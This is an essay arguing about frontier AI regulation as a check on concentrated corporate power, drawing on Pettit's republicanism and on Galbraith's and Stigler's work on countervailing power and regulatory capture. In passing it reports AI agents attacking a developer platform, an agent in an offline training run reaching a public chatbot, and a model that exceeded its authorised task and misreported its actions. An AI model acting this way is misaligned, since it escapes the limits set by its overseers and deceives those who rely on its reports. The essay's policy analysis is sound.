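# Frontier AI regulation as a democratic check on AI companies

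## Who decides about catastrophic AI risk, and what the argument claims

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to companies training the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers and legislators call these companies frontier developers, though each law defines the term differently. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Much of this regulation concerns catastrophic risk, which is the risk of mass death or comparable damage because somebody misuses a model (to make a biological weapon, for instance) or people lose control of it.

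Most arguments for regulating frontier developers are about safety, but another is about power. A handful of companies now decide, largely on their own, how much catastrophic risk everybody else will live with. Proponents of regulation argue that public oversight would make power less concentrated by moving some of these decisions to institutions that answer to voters. Safety and less concentrated power do not always go together. A legislature could make a catastrophe less likely by giving one official a veto over every new model, which would concentrate power. It could also divide authority among many bodies without making anybody safer.

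### What the companies decide alone

A company makes these decisions at each stage of a model's development. It first chooses how large a model to train, which skills to give it, and how much of the work of building new models to hand to existing ones. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies across the industry have begun using models this way, including Anthropic, which he heads. The company then chooses which dangers to test for and what result would count as alarming. Next it weighs the remaining risk against the expected benefits, and finally it picks a release date. For example, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first release of its model, Claude, for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to set off a race.

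Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, is the fullest public account of how a company makes such decisions. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's staff write a Risk Report every three to six months. They describe the threats they considered, the test results, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Other employees review the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy. The strictest provisions apply once a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model meets that threshold.

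Outsiders know this much because Anthropic published it. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that no other frontier company gives a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They add that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

### Two uses of that discretion in 2026

Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Until 2026 Anthropic presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. As Williams and Freund point out, the policy allowed exceptions. At first Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme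 emergency". From the second version on, it could do so whenever a rival had reached, or was about to reach, the same level of capability without equivalent protections.

Version 3.0, in force from February 24, 2026, dropped the promise. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will maintain whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and it says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such an argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards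 are as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race where some firms are careful and others are not, which is perhaps the most likely case.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others go on, the least careful firms set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Williams and Freund, who were less critical, accept that the collective action problem is real and note that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a pledge the company would not have kept.

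Whichever reading is right, the procedure for changing the policy determines who holds power over it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. Nobody outside this group had to consent to the end of the pledge. The changelog in a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July.

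Anthropic's explanation suggests that AI companies have less choice than the word "power" implies, because they must keep up with their rivals. But they still choose among the options that competition leaves them, and competition doesn't make them answerable to the people at risk. Anthropic also states that its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which of those arguments are adequate.

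OpenAI used the same kind of discretion to be more cautious when it announced a slowdown on August 18, 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a July incident in which the company's AI agents attacked the developer platform Hugging Face, and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability on OpenAI's own scale. Heath (2026) reported for TIME, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

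A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models.

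On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond its authorised task and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" and that with safety "there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

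OpenAI set the bar itself and decided which trade-offs to accept. Earlier the same month, it had gone ahead with the predecessor model, GPT-6 Astra, despite rating it "Critical" in cybersecurity. OpenAI also made the decision to restart training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1 and that OpenAI disclosed this on October 23. On October 22, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The pauses may well have been right, and none of this makes them insincere. But a company that pauses at its own discretion can also resume whenever it sees fit, and the public learned of this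 restart three weeks after it happened.

### To whom the companies already answer

Frontier developers do face some checks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove board members and the chief executive, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that rival models are just as dangerous. Employees with regular clearance see the unredacted reports and can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep them from raising safety concerns in public. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound.

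Investors have more influence, but their incentives conflict. Shareholders don't want a disaster that destroys the company, but they also don't want it to fall behind, and they can lose no more than they invested, however much damage others suffer. The sums are large. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* mentions the executives' calls for a slower pace alongside Anthropic's draft filing for a stock market listing and the $20 billion that xAI raised in a single funding round. Customers can take their business elsewhere, which puts pressure on a company to fix the faults they notice.

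AI companies are subject to the same general laws on crime, contract and compensation as other companies. Newer statutes in California, New York and Illinois also require frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Under these laws, the company still decides whether to train or release a model.

Each of these checks either belongs to people with a particular tie to the firm or operates mainly after harm has occurred. Someone who is not a shareholder, employee or subscriber is as exposed to an engineered pandemic as someone who is, but she has no vote on the release, and a lawsuit afterwards may be worth little to her. Steven Boykey Sidley, a columnist for the Daily Maverick, calls this the consent problem. He quotes Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, who complains that about six people are deciding the future of eight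 billion without asking them. The figure is rhetorical, but the gap between those who decide and those who are exposed exists whatever the exact number.

### The argument in five premises

People have argued for several years that regulation would close some of this gap. GovAI's *Frontier AI Regulation*, written soon after President Biden's executive order on AI, complains that constructing an apartment building gets more public oversight than making a frontier model, and demands that the public have a say. In 2024 the British peer Beeban Kidron made a constitutional version of the argument in *AI companies have to become democratically accountable*, writing that when technology companies do not answer to elected governments, those governments can no longer answer to their voters.

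After the American midterm elections of November 2026, Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, made the claim most directly in a Business Times op-ed, *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*. The companies, she writes, have "far too much power to decide unilaterally which risks the public will bear", and assessing such risks "is the proper responsibility of elected officials". She wants independent, well-funded bodies to enforce the rules, and a pause in developing the most advanced models until lawmakers have settled who is liable for harm. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so she overstates the case when she says that no other industry may assess its own products and declare them safe to release. But a federal agency writes the standards carmakers must meet and can order a recall, while frontier developers mostly write their own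 standards.

Some of the people who hold this power agree that it is a problem. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranked AI companies among the dangers of AI, after authoritarian governments: "I think the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He cited their data centres, their expertise and their daily influence over tens or hundreds of millions of users, and concluded that their governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". A month later he told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and that each needs checks.

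Such statements are evidence that the worry extends beyond the industry's critics, but they do not settle who should act on it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September call for a slower pace, Karpf (2026) welcomes the diagnosis but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all, especially when Amodei's company is winning the race.

Put together, the argument has five premises:

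1. Companies already hold decisions that expose the public to catastrophic risk.
2. The people exposed cannot hold the companies to account.
3. Oversight moves part of those decisions to public institutions.
4. Those institutions are more answerable than the companies.
5. The power they gain is smaller, or better checked, than the power the companies lose.

If all five premises are true, regulation reduces concentrated power. The events of 2026 support premise 1 well and premise 2 to a large extent. But these two premises only describe a problem, and someone could accept both and prefer a different solution. For example, Abdul El-Sayed, a new American senator, has voiced support for a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies, and Amodei would like more bodies of the kind that can dismiss him.

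The case for regulation in particular rests on premises 3, 4 and 5, and each can fail separately. Premise 3 is false of a law that requires companies to file reports that nobody reviews. Premise 4 is a comparison, and its result depends on where a person lives. An American regulator is indirectly accountable to American voters, but a resident of Lagos or Jakarta can vote out neither the regulator nor the company's board. Premise 5 concerns what remains after the transfer. Amodei's June proposal shows the sort of bargain the argument's defenders have in mind. The government could block a model after a third party had tested it, but only because of four named risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. The government would gain a veto, while the company would keep the ability to build the model and direct its use.

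Lawmakers have four main tools for moving information or decisions out of AI companies. A disclosure duty requires a developer to tell the state or the public how it manages risk and what has gone wrong. In an independent audit, a body outside the company examines the developer's safety claims. A public authority can issue a stop order to forbid a model's release or have the model withdrawn. Tort liability requires a developer to pay for harm it wrongfully causes to others, who enforce this duty through private lawsuits. It leaves decisions with the company but makes bad ones more expensive.

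### The opposing charge

Critics say that safety rules would concentrate power. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative in October 2026, makes this case against the companies that ask for regulation. The argument is that established firms can spare the money for testing, auditing and reporting but newcomers cannot, so the rules would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from start-ups and openly available models that might displace them. An agreement among the leading firms to slow down together would look like a cartel in most other industries, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Critics also worry about the state, because an authority that can forbid a model holds a new power over everyone who builds or uses one. One can see the danger without distrusting anyone's motives. In *The Adolescence of Technology*,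 Amodei (2026) grants that regulation often backfires, and that it coerces people who doubt these risks and who may turn out to be right.

The critics can accept premise 1, since their complaint about incumbents presupposes that a few companies are already very powerful. They dispute premise 5, and often premise 4, and much of the dispute depends on which companies a given rule binds. Amodei's proposal would apply only to models above a threshold of computing power, which would exempt most small firms but not a newcomer trying to build a model as large as the incumbents'.

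## Domination: when power over others is unchecked

Premise 5 holds that the power regulators gain is smaller, or better checked, than the power companies lose. Judging this premise requires an account of what makes power over other people objectionable. The most developed account comes from republicanism, a school of political philosophy named after the Roman republic and unrelated to the American party. Its leading contemporary figure, the Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit, set out this account in *Republicanism* (1997) and *On the People's Terms* (2012). He understands freedom as the absence of domination. A person is dominated when others have power over her that they can use at will, even if they never use it.

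### The kindly master

Republican philosophers think a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and leaves him alone, because he still has a master. On the view that Isaiah Berlin made famous in the twentieth century, this slave has a good deal of freedom, since people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* points out that, on this view, a slave would also become freer, and not just better off, as he learned to read his master's moods and stay out of trouble.

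In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Philip Pettit (2024) defines domination in a choice as the extent to which another agent can interfere in it at that agent's discretion, meaning with little difficulty or danger. The ability may be lasting or temporary, and the agent need not exercise it. To interfere is to remove an option, replace it with a more burdensome one (by attaching a penalty, for example) or mislead the person about it. Pettit compares a choice to a set of doors and argues that freedom requires not only that all of them be open, as Berlin held, but also that no doorkeeper be able to close them.

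Interference can also occur without domination. In one of Pettit's examples, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When she asks for it that evening and Bob refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on her terms.

Domination matters most when it affects what Pettit calls the basic liberties. These are the choices a person needs to function in her society, such as speaking, associating with others, moving about and changing jobs. He thinks the law protects people well enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

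### A well-meaning company

An AI company with good intentions and a strict safety policy is rather like the kindly master, though its power is much narrower. If the policy is excellent and the staff follow it, the public is safer than it would be with a careless company. But if the company can rewrite the policy at any time, the public's safety depends on the company's continued goodwill.

In February 2026, for example, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. On the republican view, the public was already under Anthropic's power, because the company had been able to change the policy ever since it issued the first version. The revision only made this visible. The republican complaint therefore applies whether or not the revision was justified.

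Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can remove the chief executive, which limits his personal power, and the company could argue that he is therefore not a master. But the people exposed to the risk control neither body, so the company as a whole can still act at its own discretion.

Republican theorists disagree about how much control is enough. Frank Lovett argues that power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals, known to everybody concerned, reliably control it, even when circumstances change. Pettit sets a democratic standard, which requires the people subject to the power to control it themselves, directly or indirectly. A voluntary safety policy meets neither standard. Everybody can read it, but the company can change it when circumstances change, and the people subject to the company's power have no say.

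The two accounts differ on public agencies. A resident of Lagos has no control over an American regulator, so by Pettit's standard the regulator's power over the risks she bears is as arbitrary as the company's. By Lovett's standard, clear and binding rules would give her some protection even though she cannot vote in American elections.

### Private and public domination

Republican theorists traditionally distinguish domination by private parties, *dominium*, from domination by the state, *imperium* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Domination"). A frontier developer's unchecked power over the public is private domination, and law is the usual remedy. Some laws protect people directly by forbidding or regulating dangerous conduct, as a stop order does. Others let people protect themselves, for instance by forming a union or suing under tort law.

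On Berlin's view, every such law takes away some freedom, even if the result is worth it. Republicans deny this and argue that a law curbing one party's arbitrary power over another can leave people freer, provided that the state does not make or apply it arbitrarily.

That condition is hard to meet, since a state strong enough to protect people from powerful companies is probably strong enough to dominate both the people and the companies. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, is willing to assume that the domination of a collective body matters only because of its effect on the individuals within it. On that assumption, an agency that could ruin a developer at will would wrong the developer's founders and staff, but not the company itself.

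Pettit argues that a state does not dominate people if they have an equal share in controlling how it chooses and imposes its laws. He therefore does not conclude that the state should be weak. Citizens need several kinds of control. Disciplinary control, as Pettit calls it, limits officials in advance through the rule of law, checks and balances, entrenched rights and a duty to justify decisions by reasons that all sides consider relevant. Contestatory control lets people challenge decisions in the courts, the media and the streets, for which they need information about what the government is doing.

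Selectional control concerns who holds office. Pettit wants voters to elect legislators, but he prefers appointment for specialised bodies such as courts and statistical offices, as long as the appointments are transparent and the officials accountable. Elections would tempt these officials to please their supporters. By the same reasoning, the head of an AI agency would not need to stand for election.

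Contestation is especially important for regulators, because no statute can foresee every case and officials must use judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Congress has given it wide discretion, but this need not reduce anyone's freedom as long as the bank answers to a public understanding of its goals and the means it may use. For contestation to work, officials must give reasons that the public can examine, everyone must have an equal opportunity to object, and an impartial forum must hear the objections.

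Pettit's test for whether these arrangements are good enough is that people who dislike a decision should be able to regard it as tough luck rather than the work of a will hostile or indifferent to them. If an agency blocked a developer's model, the developer would need good reason to believe that the agency would have treated a rival's model the same way.

### One release decision, made twice

In 1996 Pettit defined domination as the capacity to interfere "with impunity and at will" in certain choices that another person could make. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, considers this the clearest statement of the idea. Together with Pettit's account of popular control, it suggests four questions about any decision that exposes other people to danger:

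1. Who holds the decision?
2. On what grounds may they use it?
3. Who can contest it?
4. What happens if they abuse it?

The answers show which agent can interfere, whether it can do so at will, whether the people affected have any control, and whether the agent acts with impunity.

In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after rating the model "Critical" in cybersecurity. The decision belonged to OpenAI's leaders, whom nobody outside the company had chosen to make it. They based it on a scale of dangerous capabilities and a standard for safeguards, both of which OpenAI had written and could rewrite. Employees could object and critics could publish, but a hospital worried about attacks on its computers had no regular procedure for challenging the release beforehand. If the release was reckless, OpenAI could expect lawsuits and lost customers once harm followed, but few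 consequences if it happened to hurt nobody.

Now suppose a statute had given an agency the power to forbid the release. The elected government appoints an official for a fixed term to hold this veto. She can block a model only for dangers listed in the statute, such as the four in Amodei's June proposal, and she must publish her reasons. OpenAI can appeal to a court. If she blocks the model to punish the company for its politics, the court can overturn her order, the government can dismiss her for misconduct, and voters can punish the government if it protects her.

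If the official approves Astra, the hospital bears the risk. A right of appeal limited to developers would protect OpenAI from the agency, but it wouldn't protect the hospital from a bad approval. Since republicans want everyone to be equally able to contest decisions, the hospital, or a group representing people in its position, should also have a way to object.

The agency compares well only because of how the statute is written. Suppose instead that the statute let the official act "in the public interest" and keep her reasons secret, that no one could appeal her decisions, and that the president could dismiss her at will. She, or the president, would then decide as freely as OpenAI did. Premise 3 would be true, because a public institution would make the decision, but premise 5 would probably be false.

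Even a well-designed veto gives the agency power over people who want to use the model. A release now needs the consent of both OpenAI and the agency. That helps people who fear the model, since either can stop it. But if the hospital wants to use Astra to find flaws in its own software, it needs both to agree to the release. The critics of regulation are right about this problem, and narrow grounds for a veto and a quick appeal reduce it without removing it.

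### Whether imposing a risk is interference

Republican political theorists developed their theory of domination for relationships such as slavery, marriage and employment, in which one party can single out another. A company that releases a dangerous model usually doesn't single anyone out, and may never harm anyone. Exposing people to a risk may not interfere with their choices at all.

Pettit's definition leaves room for this, because in his 2026 draft, replacing an option includes making it more likely that choosing it will have bad consequences. If a model makes an engineered pandemic more likely, going to work, visiting relatives and travelling become more dangerous. These are basic liberties, or close to them.

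One difficulty is that Pettit, in 1996, described interference as a "more or less intentional attempt" to worsen somebody's choices. Hamilton gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat, which spoils her plan but does her no injustice. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably be an accident or somebody else's crime, which looks more like the case of the seat than that of the slave. However, the company knowingly decides to release the model. In the 2026 draft, Pettit requires dominators to be aware of their power, and a company that publishes reports on catastrophic risk can hardly claim to be unaware. He also argues that the law should curb the power to act with "negligent indifference" to other people's interests.

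Another difficulty is that almost everything people do puts others at some risk. If every added risk counted as interference, every driver would dominate every pedestrian. Pettit can avoid this conclusion because he sees no need to protect people against trivial penalties. Drivers also don't impose risks entirely at will, since they need a licence, must obey the rules of the road and have to pay for the harm they wrongfully cause. A charge of domination is therefore plausible only when the risk is serious and someone imposes it knowingly and at their own discretion.

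Frontier developers seem to meet this description, although the argument is less secure than the one about the slave because people dispute how serious the risk is. Someone who thinks AI models will never cause a catastrophe has no reason to accept that the companies dominate her in this way.

### Why switching products does not help

AI companies could argue that their customers keep them in check, and republican theorists take this kind of argument seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, domination can be reduced either by curbing a master's power or by making people less dependent on him, and well-ordered markets may help. A worker with ten possible employers has less reason to flatter her boss. Similarly, a subscriber who dislikes how ChatGPT handles her data can move to Claude.

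But leaving ChatGPT doesn't by itself lower her chance of dying in an engineered pandemic, and a farmer who has never used a chatbot has no subscription to cancel. Switching could reduce the risk only by changing how the company behaves. Even then, the subscriber alone would bear the inconvenience of a change that benefits everyone, so few people will switch for this reason.

Competition between AI companies doesn't divide this power among them either. If any one of five developers can release a catastrophic model without the consent of the other four, the public is subject to the full power of each.

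### The objection from possible coalitions

Some philosophers argue that domination is everywhere. If they are right, the concept cannot be used to distinguish a well-regulated industry from an unregulated one. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Thomas Simpson imagines three masters and a slave. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two together could. If one is ready to attack and the other two refuse, the slave is plainly dominated, because he depends on the goodwill of those two. Simpson then supposes that all three are benevolent.

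Simpson argues that nothing important has changed, because the slave still has reason to stay on good terms with his masters, and only their own convictions restrain them. Republicans don't accept a single master's convictions as a check, because he could abandon them. Simpson adds the case of a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, who draws water from a village well. The villagers would once have attacked him for it, and he is safe now only because they have all come to reject caste.

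Any group of people could join forces against any individual, so Simpson concludes that everyone who lives in society suffers domination, including presidents and generals. The state cannot solve this problem, because citizens need the power to resist their government in order to control it, and they could also use that power against any one of their fellow citizens.

Niko Kolodny makes a similar argument in a 2023 book. He attributes to republicans the claims that any kind of will can dominate, including a group's, and that the mere possibility of interference is enough for domination. If both claims are true, he argues, nobody can escape domination.

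Lovett and Pettit replied to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), and Pettit extends the reply to Kolodny in his 2026 draft. He distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent might come to exist. A master can whip his slave now, but strangers who might one day conspire against someone are not yet an agent, so they don't yet have power over her. But a group can dominate without formal organisation. Pettit describes a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the others would back him if he told a customer to leave. That group dominates the customer as soon as she walks in.

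This reply defeats the claim that everybody always suffers domination. It is less convincing about the three benevolent masters, who could quickly agree to act together. They are not yet a group agent mainly because none of them expects the others to join in, and that depends on their goodwill. Simpson seems right that freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. Pettit accepts something close to this when he writes that law alone cannot give people an undominated status.

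The dispute matters less for AI regulation than for the theory as a whole, because OpenAI, Anthropic and any government agency are organised bodies that can already make decisions and carry them out. But Pettit's distinction limits what each side can claim. Critics cannot show that an agency dominates anyone just because it might one day acquire powers its statute doesn't grant, and supporters of regulation cannot show that companies dominate the public as a cartel merely because they might form one. Such possibilities matter only in proportion to how likely they are.

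When someone already holds power over a person, Pettit thinks that person has reason to worry about how likely the power is to be used, and a separate reason to object to the power itself. A technical safeguard that halved the chance of a catastrophe but left every decision with the company would address only the worry about likelihood.

Kolodny would replace domination with subordination, meaning ranking as another person's inferior. Subordination fits catastrophic AI risk rather badly. As Pettit reports the view, nobody can be inferior to a collective body, and subordination arises only between people in a genuine relationship, at least one of whom is aware of the difference in power. On this view, the farmer who has never heard of OpenAI isn't subordinate to its chief executive, though she is as exposed to his decisions as anyone. The two theories still lead to similar standards for judging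 regulators. Kolodny also wants officials to act for impersonal reasons, answer to citizens and give them equal opportunity for influence, though he leaves open whether equal influence is strictly necessary.

### Republican arguments about AI

Most work that applies the theory to AI concerns the influence of algorithms on their users. Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media dominate people in two ways. First, they can shape what individuals do and think, while individuals have no means of holding the developers to account. For example, a man shopping for an engagement ring has to use a private browser window so that advertisements on other devices don't spoil the surprise. Second, the algorithms let executives and foreign actors influence elections. Hamilton's cases fit Pettit's definition fairly easily, since manipulation is a form of interference.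 Extending the charge to catastrophic risk also requires the argument that imposing a risk can be interference.

Hamilton thinks national regulation is too weak for multinational companies. He criticises Jamie Susskind, the author of *The Digital Republic*, for mostly leaving aside global governance. He also objects to Susskind's proposal that algorithms should meet moral standards chosen democratically, because a majority's standards may violate some people's freedom. For republicans like Pettit, democracy is valuable because it protects people from domination, and a popular law can fail to do that.

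In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Daniel Bogiatzis-Gibbons puts more trust in democratic decisions. He complains that experts and interest groups settle most questions about AI among themselves, through technical standards and accountability procedures. In his stronger version of democratic control, the public would also decide, partly through citizens' assemblies, whether to use AI in a given field at all. He accepts that states are very unlikely to give non-citizens a vote, so the resident of Lagos would probably still not have one.

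Companies could try to fill this gap by consulting the public or publishing more information. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal argue that this would not make AI governance democratic. They distinguish "democratic agents", who make rules on behalf of others, from "agents of democracy", who merely strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. An organisation can be a democratic agent only if voters have authorised it directly or a body authorised by voters has delegated authority to it. Nobody has authorised AI companies to make rules for the public, so they can at best be agents of democracy, and only if their commitments are sincere.

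By this standard, Anthropic's calls for outside judges of safety may strengthen accountability, but they don't entitle Anthropic to decide which risks other people will bear. An agency set up by an elected legislature has delegated authority, which supports premise 4 for that country's citizens. Yet the companies keep what Erman and Furendal call epistemic authority, because officials rely on them to explain what the models can do. Even an agency with all the legal powers it needs may depend on the companies' judgment when deciding how to use them.

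## Countervailing power and the capture of regulators

An agency that relies on AI companies to explain what their models can do may end up serving those companies. Such regulatory capture threatens premise 4 because a captured agency answers to the industry instead of voters. The usual remedy is to give other groups enough power to resist the industry. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether such groups form on their own and whom they protect.

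### Power on the other side of the market

In *American Capitalism* (1952), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that the customers, suppliers and workers of large corporations had developed the power to restrain them. He called this countervailing power. Economists had traditionally relied on competition to restrain corporations, since a manufacturer who overcharged would lose customers to one who didn't. By the middle of the century, however, a few firms dominated many industries and avoided competing on price. Galbraith used countervailing power to explain why these firms did not exploit Americans more than they did.

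Galbraith's main example, in a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), is the steel industry. As late as the early 1920s, steelworkers worked a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight. A customer who disliked a mill's prices could buy elsewhere, but a worker usually couldn't move and needed the job. Workers later formed a union, which in Galbraith's view ended the companies' ability to use their power so callously. He thought the union owed its existence more to the companies' power than to its own leaders, because workers wanted protection from that power and a strong union could claim part of the companies' monopoly profits. He found the strongest unions where corporations were strong, as in cars, steel and rubber. Agriculture had almost no unions, despite persistent attempts to form them in California, where large farms had considerable power over their labourers.

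Large buyers can have the same effect as unions. For instance, a national grocery chain can force a food producer to lower its wholesale prices. The evidence is mixed. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) cites studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services in which large buyers got discounts only where several suppliers competed. If that holds generally, countervailing power depends on competition and can't simply replace it.

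Frontier developers face some countervailing power from their own employees. In 2026, after heavy protest from OpenAI employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a planned $25 million donation to a political group that opposes strict AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). Skilled AI researchers are hard to replace, which gives them leverage.

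But the farmer who has never used a chatbot neither buys from OpenAI nor sells to it, so she has no business to withhold and cannot bargain for a share of its profits. Galbraith's mechanism therefore does little to protect most of the people premise 2 describes. He accepted that countervailing power sometimes fails to appear, and thought supporting it had become a major task of government.

### Stigler's objection

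The economist George Stigler attacked the theory in a 1954 article, *The Economist Plays with Blocs*. He complained that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful parties would eliminate monopoly profits instead of dividing them. A steel company and its union, for example, could agree on high wages and high prices, and steel buyers would pay for both.

Galbraith's own account makes this likely, because workers organise partly to get a share of the profits. He also describes unions in coal mining and clothing that took over price regulation from employers too weak to do it themselves. Some later theory also supports Stigler. Snyder reports that in models with competing retailers, giving a retailer more power over its suppliers can raise consumer prices.

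The objection is more serious when the potential harm is catastrophic. Suppose a large bank negotiates early access to a powerful model at a low price, and the developer skips some tests to deliver it on time. Both gain, but most of the added risk falls on other people. An agency could make a similar bargain, in which the company gets a lenient review and the officials get credit for a thriving industry. A strong regulator is therefore not a sufficient check on a strong company, and the people who bear the risk need some power of their own.

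### How an industry captures its regulator

Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually seek regulation and that governments design and run it mainly to benefit those industries. A government can help an industry by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitutes and fixing prices. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new major airline since it was created in 1938.

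A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each of five firms while costing each consumer a few dollars. The firms will hire lobbyists and support politicians who help them. Most consumers will never hear of the rule, and those who do would spend more fighting it than they could save, so the majority can lose even when every official is honest.

Capture can also be cruder. *Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Minerals Management Service, the American agency that oversaw offshore drilling when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon platform killed eleven workers in 2010. Investigators found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and some illegal payments from oil companies and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished it and divided its work among three new agencies.

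Most influence is legal, and some of it is useful to the regulator, so an official can depend on the industry without taking a bribe. Officials need technical information that the companies have, and they need skilled staff, but many people with the right skills have worked in the industry or hope to. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, mention Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs who became an adviser to the AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it. Companies also fund campaigns, as well as research that officials later consult. They help write rules too, since they know best which wording is workable and which would be expensive for them.

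Regulatory capture can produce rules that are too weak, which spare the industry costs, or too strict, which can protect it from newcomers. Sincere campaigners may help pass the strict rules, a pattern economists call "Bootleggers and Baptists" after the Baptists who wanted bars closed on Sundays and the bootleggers who profited when they were. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts advocates of AI safety as the Baptists. But a rule that profits a company may also prevent harm, so the company's gain does not show that the advocates are wrong. One has to look at the rule's wording to see whom it protects.

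### Giving a third party the regulator's information

Ian Ayres, an American legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a remedy for capture in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They noticed that good regulation and capture flourish in similar conditions. When the same officials and managers deal with each other for years, they can build trust and solve problems without going to court, but they can also become too comfortable with each other. Rotating officials and removing their discretion would make capture harder but also destroy much of the useful cooperation.

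Ayres and Braithwaite propose adding a public-interest group to the relationship between regulator and firm, an arrangement they call tripartism. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the statute. If officials overlook a violation, the group can see it and act on it. A company that wants to capture the regulator then has to win over the group too.

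In AI regulation, an association of hospitals could receive the unredacted results of a developer's cyber tests. If the agency approved a model despite alarming results, the association could ask a court to review the approval. This would give the hospital in the GPT-6 Astra example a way to object, which it lacked. A legislature could in principle also admit a group that represents people abroad, although few legislatures would be keen to.

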